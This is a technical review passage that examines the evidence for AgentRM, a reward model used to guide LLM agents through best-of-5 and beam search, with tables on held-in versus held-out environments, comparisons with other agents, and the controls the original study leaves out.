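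Choosing among options before executing them also saves time when execution is slow. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write machine-learning programs, each of which can take hours to run. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs of programs to predict which would score higher. It was right on 79.4 per cent of new pairs, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for general LLM judges. In three agents, it cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and average scores were higher than the originals or within 0.01 of them. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so the result does not show that the model would work on an unfamiliar task.

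A selector that was right on only 56 per cent of pairs lowered the final score of all three agents. A random choice among attempts does little harm, as noted earlier, but two of these agents had previously run their programs and compared the results, and the selector replaced that information with nearly random guesses. Lee and colleagues also proved that predicting the result of an action cannot improve on the best possible choice from the same inputs, because only real execution adds evidence. A program that uses AgentRM to score actions before execution therefore gives up the information the replies would have provided. The loss was only half a point overall in the nine simulated environments, but it could be larger where replies are harder to predict.

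### What happens as the search grows

On PDDL, one of the text games, Xia and colleagues increased the number of complete attempts from 8 to 128. Results kept improving with the explicit model, improved only a little with the LLM judge, and eventually declined with the implicit model. The judge was at a disadvantage because it used a single prompt, and the program cut off any text beyond the model's limit. The test covers only 60 tasks in one environment, so it is weak evidence that explicit models can support a large search elsewhere.

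Beam search with another reward model shows how much the training can matter. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained a model to predict both the value of each step and the change in value from the step before. The second part adds this term to the training loss:

[(q̂ₜ − q̂ₜ₋₁) − (qₜ − qₜ₋₁)]²,

where q is the target value of a step and q̂ is the prediction. Suppose the targets for two successive steps are 0.5 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.7 have the same squared errors as predictions of 0.6 and 0.5, but only the second pair shows progress as a setback. The added term is 0 for the first pair and 0.04 for the second, so training corrects mistakes about the direction of change more strongly.

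The table gives success rates on Webshop with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy model. In a 4 × 4 search, the program keeps four states and samples four actions from each.

| Reward model | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes only | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Step values only | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

The value-only model's drop from 59.0 to 54.5 could be chance, since there were only 100 test tasks and it was that model's only drop across two policy models and three environments. AgentPRM improved with every increase in width in all six combinations, and its 21.5-point lead in the widest search on Webshop is too large to be chance. The outcome-only model showed the clearest decline. With a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, its score on Webshop fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the beam widened. That model was trained to score finished attempts, but beam search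 uses it to score partial ones.

The progress term explains only part of AgentPRM's lead. The value-only model learned to give every step the final reward of its attempt, while AgentPRM used more refined estimates that drew on its own predictions for neighbouring steps. Removing the progress term lowered scores in a separate test, but a model whose value labels came from 16 extra simulations per step reached 70.5 in the widest Webshop search, which suggests that better labels matter too. AgentRM's explicit model also learned from values averaged over several simulations, so the weak value-only results do not show that this model would stop improving in the same way.

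A wider search can do worse because it gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a score as the candidate's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Suppose that one of n candidates is right and that its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The best-scoring wrong candidate is likely to be one with a lucky error, worth about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) on average. The right candidate gets no such bonus. The bonus overtakes the difference in quality when the number of candidates exceeds

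n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, and about eight if Δ is twice σ. For the 25 candidates in AgentRM's beam search, Δ would have to be about 2.5 times σ. This limit is stricter than necessary, because beam search keeps five candidates and drops the right one only if at least five wrong ones score higher.

Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on 5,975 reasoning questions, not agent tasks, using three policy models and beam widths of one to four. With a trained process reward model, a beam width of four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. At the same width, accuracy stayed level for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two when the score was each policy model's confidence in its own text.

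Random error alone does not fully explain such losses. Beyond the limit, a wrong candidate tends to have the top score, but under the same assumptions the right candidate is still more likely to be selected than in a random draw. Independent errors of equal size can therefore shrink the gains from a wider search, but performance declines only if errors favour failures or scores vary more for failures than for successes.

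For example, suppose one attempt in 50 fails in a way that the reward model scores above every success. A set of 8 attempts contains such a failure 15 per cent of the time, and a set of 128 contains one 92 per cent of the time. More training data of the same kind may not remove the error. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) shows that a model whose bias can be as large as B can rank two actions in the wrong order whenever their true values differ by 2B or less, however many attempts it is trained on.

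Improving the reward model can help far more than widening the search. In an idealised calculation by Lee and colleagues, a selector that ranks 61.5 per cent of pairs correctly needs 907 candidates to match one that ranks 79.4 per cent correctly with only 8.

### One reward model, several policy models

AgentRM was trained on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model, but it can score attempts by any policy. Xia and colleagues used it for best-of-5 with five other policy models, including AgentGen, a version of LLaMA-3-8B fine-tuned on synthetic agent data. The last two columns give the average gains, weighted by the number of test tasks, in environments where AgentRM was trained and in those where it was not. Averaging the two columns does not exactly reproduce the published overall gains.

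| Policy model | Greedy search | Best-of-5 | Published gain | Gain, held-in | Gain, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 43.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| AgentGen (8B) | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 | 59.3 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 7.0 |

Xia and colleagues describe the 12.6-point gain for LLaMA-3-70B as weak-to-strong generalisation, because experience from a weaker agent helped a stronger one. A developer can therefore collect training data with a cheap agent and use the reward model with an expensive one. Most of this gain came from familiar environments, especially Sciworld (+27.7) and Alfworld (+23.5). The gain averaged a much smaller but still useful 7 points in unfamiliar environments.

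The 8-billion-parameter agent supplied the attempts, but the environments supplied the rewards, which were correct whatever the agent's ability. The result therefore does not show that a weak model's judgement is enough to supervise a strong one, and it provides little evidence about tasks whose outcomes nobody can check.

A stronger policy is more likely to include a success among its five attempts, so the pattern in the table does not show that AgentRM judges stronger policies more accurately. LLaMA-3.2-1B scored only 4.0 on Sciworld with greedy search, which left AgentRM few good attempts to choose from. Comparing each result with the score from picking the best of the same five attempts by true reward would separate AgentRM's accuracy from the quality of the attempts.

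Qwen2.5-14B had a good average with AgentRM, but its score on ToolQuery fell by 31.7 points, from 80.0 to 48.3. The paper's discussion of these results does not mention the drop. The environment alone cannot be the cause, because on the same tasks AgentRM raised the score of LLaMA-3-70B by 2.7 points and that of LLaMA-3.2-3B by 12.8. AgentRM may have scored Qwen's failed attempts above its successful ones, or Qwen may have done much worse when it sampled its actions than in greedy search. Choosing at random among the same five attempts would show which explanation is right.

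## Checking the results on unfamiliar tasks

AgentRM's headline result is a gain of 8.8 points, from 52.7 with greedy search to 61.5 with best-of-5 and the explicit reward model. That is an average over all nine environments, including the three in which the reward model trained. The full results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, without any fine-tuning of the policy, are:

| Environment | Greedy search | Best-of-5, explicit | Best-of-5, implicit | Best-of-5, LLM judge | Beam search, explicit |
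|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop (held-in) | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 64.4 |
| Alfworld (held-in) | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| Sciworld (held-in) | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 51.7 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 79.3 |
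| ToolOperation | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 40.6 |
| Overall, as published | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 63.3 |

### The held-out environments alone

Xia and colleagues give no average for the six held-out environments. The averages below were calculated for this report from the table above, weighted by the number of test tasks.

| Environments | Test tasks | Greedy search | Best-of-5, explicit | Best-of-5, implicit | Best-of-5, LLM judge | Beam search, explicit |
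|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three held-in | 424 | 53.7 | 61.5 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 64.2 |
| Six held-out | 317 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 60.6 |
| Held-out without BabyAI | 205 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 54.9 |
| Held-out without BabyAI and Maze | 180 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 46.9 | 52.5 |

The same calculation for all nine environments gives averages up to 0.6 points lower than the published ones. The reason is unclear, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

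With best-of-5, the explicit model gained 9.8 points on unfamiliar tasks and 7.8 on familiar ones, so the familiar tasks do not inflate the headline figure. However, about two thirds of the gain on unfamiliar tasks comes from BabyAI, where the score rose by 18.5 points. Xia and colleagues note that BabyAI resembles Alfworld and Sciworld, two environments used to train the reward model. The BabyAI result is therefore better evidence of transfer to a related environment than to an entirely new kind of task.

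Without BabyAI, the gain is about 5 points on 205 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs on that many tasks can be as high as 5 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because both methods attempted the same tasks and partial credit tends to vary less than all-or-nothing scores. With all six environments included, the standard error is at most 4 points, so the 9.8-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

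Maze accounts for two thirds of the gain that remains after excluding BabyAI. Its 28-point rise is only 7 more successes in 25 tasks. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. The average gain across the other four environments together is 1.9 points. Scores rose in Jericho, ToolQuery and ToolOperation but fell in PDDL, from 37.7 to 33.3.

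Beam search scored 1.8 points higher than best-of-5 in the published average, but almost all of this advantage comes from familiar environments. On the held-out tasks it added only 0.1 points while using about five times the computation. It did much better on PDDL, worse on Maze, and slightly worse on both sets of tool tasks. These differences may be noise, but the results give no reason to expect that beam search is generally worth the extra computation in a new environment.

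GPT-4o scored 60.4 on the same six environments by the same calculation, level with the 8-billion-parameter policy guided by AgentRM. It scored 69.8 on PDDL, more than twice the best-of-5 score, but 20 points lower than best-of-5 on ToolQuery.

### The lead over general agents

The AgentRM abstract also reports a 4.0-point lead over the "top general agent", meaning a single agent trained to handle many kinds of task. That lead is for beam search, which scored 63.3 against AgentGym's 59.3. The 8.8-point gain in the same sentence is for best-of-5, which leads AgentGym by only 2.2 points.

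ATLAS, another general agent in the published table, scored higher than AgentGym. Its score of 64.9 is also 1.6 points above AgentRM with beam search. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, did not include ATLAS. The version published that summer added it but kept the claim of a 4.0-point lead.

Xia and colleagues attribute the high scores of AgentGym and ATLAS mainly to their training, which covered seven of the nine test environments. In the other two, Jericho and PDDL, ATLAS scored 18.2 and 15.8, while AgentGym scored 12.9 and 16.6. Both did worse than LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with greedy search, which scored 22.5 and 37.7. This supports the claim that training a policy on some environments can worsen its performance in others.

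AgentGym had trained on BabyAI, Maze, ToolQuery and ToolOperation, but AgentRM had not, so these four environments offer a stricter comparison. AgentRM with best-of-5 still scored higher than AgentGym in all four. It also beat ATLAS in Maze and ToolQuery, but ATLAS led by 10 points in BabyAI and 26 in ToolOperation.

AgentRefine is a more suitable comparison for unfamiliar tasks, since it had not trained on any of the five environments where the paper reports its results. Its developers fine-tuned it on synthetic environments and on examples of stronger models correcting their own mistakes. AgentRefine scored 32.3 in Jericho and 37.8 in PDDL, beating AgentRM with best-of-5 in both. AgentRM scored higher in the other three, including BabyAI, where it led by 20 points. A fine-tuned policy can therefore still do well on new tasks, and the training data seem to matter a great deal.

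### The lead over specialised agents

The third headline figure, a lead of 11.4 points over the best specialised agent, comes from the three environments used to train the reward model and fine-tune the policy model, so it does not measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. For Alfworld and Sciworld, this comparison uses a different set of test tasks from the one above, so their scores are not comparable between the two tables.

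| Agent | Webshop | Alfworld | Sciworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLASS | 70.3 | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| MPO | – | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| Fine-tuned policy, greedy search | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| With LLM judge, best-of-5 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| With implicit model, best-of-5 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| With explicit model, best-of-5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |
| With explicit model, beam search | 75.3 | 96.3 | 82.6 |

The 11.4 points are the average lead of beam search over QLASS, weighted by the number of test tasks (200, 134 and 211). With best-of-5, the lead is 7.0 points. QLASS is a natural comparison because it also uses learned action values to guide a search at test time. The table's caption lists LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct for every method, but QLASS was built on an older base model, so some of the lead may come from the newer model.

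QLASS is also not the strongest specialised agent in every environment. MPO scored 80.8 on Sciworld, higher than AgentRM with best-of-5, although Xia and colleagues write that best-of-5 outperformed the top specialised agents on all tasks. Beam search's lead shrinks from 11.4 to 5.9 points when it is compared with the best specialised agent in each environment.

The comparison with the fine-tuned policy's greedy search is cleaner, because both use the same policy. Best-of-5 with the explicit model added 9.6 points on Webshop, 23.2 on Alfworld and 9.5 on Sciworld. The implicit model was just as good on Alfworld and within six points of the explicit one on the other two. It fell much further behind the explicit model with the untuned policy. A developer who wants to improve an agent only on tasks it has trained for therefore has less reason to run the tree search that the explicit model requires.

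### Changing the wording of commands

An agent can do well in a familiar environment by memorising its commands. To test for this, Xia and colleagues reworded Alfworld's commands in four ways without changing their meaning, and adjusted the environment and the examples in the prompt to match. In a fifth condition, they removed all Alfworld data from an agent's training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

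| Condition | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine | AgentRM, best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 | 54.5 |
| "Clean … using" for "clean … with" (also cool, heat) | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| "Move to" for "go to" | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| "From … take …" for "take … from …" | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 48.5 |
| No space between an object's name and number | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 49.3 |
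| Retrained without Alfworld data | 5.9 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 54.5 |
| Average | 36.3 | 36.9 | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| Standard deviation | 20.0 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

AgentRM had the highest average and the smallest spread. AgentGym and Agent-FLAN lost up to 46 points when the wording changed, which is good evidence that they had learned particular phrases. But the policy model that AgentRM guides had never trained on Alfworld, so it had not learned phrases from it. AgentRefine had not trained on Alfworld either, and its scores were also stable. On the four rewordings alone, AgentRefine averaged 50.4 and AgentRM 51.3, a difference of about one task in 134.

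The reward model, on the other hand, had trained on Alfworld, so the rewordings do test whether its scores depend on familiar phrases. Greedy-search results for the rewordings are missing, and they would show how much the reward model was still contributing. Progress rates give some indirect evidence that it was, since AgentRM never fell below 63.6 with any rewording, while greedy search scored 51.1 with the original wording. But the untrained judge reached 59.0 with the original wording, so much of this difference may come from having five attempts to choose from.

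The last condition provides no further evidence for AgentRM. Its success score of 54.5 and progress score of 67.7 are identical to the original ones, which would be very unlikely if the reward model had been retrained. Xia and colleagues probably reused the original scores because the policy had not trained on Alfworld. Reusing them makes AgentRM's average and spread look slightly better.

### Mathematics and coding

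Xia and colleagues also used AgentRM to choose among five answers to mathematics and programming problems. The policy model solved the mathematics problems using a Python interpreter.

| Benchmark | Greedy search | Best-of-5 with AgentRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.1 | 79.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 13.3 | 13.9 |

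The AgentRM paper concludes that its reward model has acquired reasoning abilities that agent tasks share with general reasoning. The scores do not support this. The answers the reward model picked scored about as well as a typical single answer, as random picks would. The gain on MATH500 was four problems in 500, and the score on GSM8K fell.

A reward model that could recognise correct solutions should have clearly raised the scores, at least on MATH500, where greedy search failed on half the problems. If the policy solved each problem half the time, five attempts would include a correct answer 97 per cent of the time, and a good selector would pick it. Real problems vary in difficulty, and the policy can't solve some of them however often it tries, but an improvement of less than one point is still only a small part of what good selection could have gained.

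The more modest conclusion, that AgentRM does little damage outside agent tasks, is sound and fits the wider evidence on reward models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that many reward models struggle when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. This is especially common among models that output only a number, as AgentRM does.

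### The missing controls

Greedy search is an awkward baseline for best-of-5 because a sampled attempt can be better or worse on average than a greedy one. The missing control, a random choice among the same five attempts, costs nothing extra, since its expected score is simply the average of the five. With the score of the best attempt as a ceiling, a developer can then calculate how much of the available gain the reward model captures:

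captured share = (score of the chosen attempts − average score) / (score of the best attempts − average score).

If the five attempts average 50, the best of each five averages 75, and the reward model's choices average 60, the reward model has achieved 40 per cent of the possible gain over choosing at random. A result of zero means it does no better than chance. For PDDL, Xia and colleagues plotted the score of the best attempt as more attempts were added, but not the average score.

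The results for the other two selectors give a rough idea of what the control would show. In ToolQuery, all three selectors scored between 81 and 83, compared with 76.1 for greedy search. In Maze, even the untrained judge gained 20 points. Part of AgentRM's gain in these environments therefore probably comes from the sampling rather than from what the reward model learned. In Sciworld and PDDL, by contrast, the judge and the implicit model scored 12 to 19 points below greedy search, which suggests that sampled attempts were often worse than greedy ones. If so, the explicit model was able to pick the better attempts in PDDL, even though it scored slightly below greedy search.

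The judge can partly stand in for the missing control, because it also had five attempts to choose from. On the held-out tasks, the explicit model beat it by 7.6 points. Without BabyAI and Maze, this lead is still 4.7 points, while the gain over greedy search nearly disappears. The lead over the judge is therefore better evidence than the gain over greedy search that AgentRM learned something useful for unfamiliar tasks. It is not conclusive, because a weak judge can do worse than random, for example if it tends to pick the first attempt in the prompt.

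Unequal computation affects the comparisons with other agents. Beam search generates about 25 times as many actions as a single attempt, and the paper describes no such search for AgentGym or ATLAS. They would probably also score higher with several attempts and a selector, since AgentRM improved the fine-tuned agent AgentGen by 5.9 points. The published comparisons do not show whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on more attempts, a larger policy model or more training.

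Xia and colleagues also report a single score for each method and environment, without estimating how much it would vary between runs. Later studies of agents in Alfworld and Webshop have been more careful. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) averages its results over three random seeds, and *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) gives the standard deviation over three evaluation runs of the same trained model. The second approach leaves out variation between training runs, but it would still help for AgentRM, especially in Maze and Jericho, which have the fewest tasks.

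The last gap, which Xia and colleagues list among their limitations, is that they did not combine their policy model with prompting methods designed for agents, such as Reflexion. In Reflexion, the agent writes comments on a failed attempt and reads them before trying again, so it can learn from each attempt, while best-of-5 makes its attempts independently. Reflexion needs some signal that an attempt has failed, which a reward model might supply. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* includes Reflexion among its baselines but does not test AgentRM.

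### Independent tests

Searches up to December 2026 found no independent replication of AgentRM and no later paper that runs the released model as a baseline. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes the method in its section on agents but does not test it. The code and data are public, so other researchers could repeat the experiments and add the random-choice control.

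The closest thing to an outside test is the AgentPRM study, in which Xi and colleagues included AgentRM in a class they call process value models. They did not run AgentRM itself, but used the simpler value-only model from their beam-search results to represent the class. They compared it with policies fine-tuned on expert examples or on their own successful attempts, using two sizes of policy in Webshop, BabyAI and TextCraft. A 4 × 4 beam search with the value-only model did better than the best fine-tuned policy in five of the six cases. With the 3-billion-parameter policy, it scored 59.0 on Webshop, compared with 48.0 for the best fine-tuned policy. The exception was TextCraft with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, where the search scored 26.8 and the fine-tuned policy 32.9.

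This supports the general idea of guiding an agent with learned values, but it doesn't test AgentRM's central claim. Xi and colleagues tested the reward models in the same environments used to train them, and again gave the fine-tuned policies only one attempt per task.
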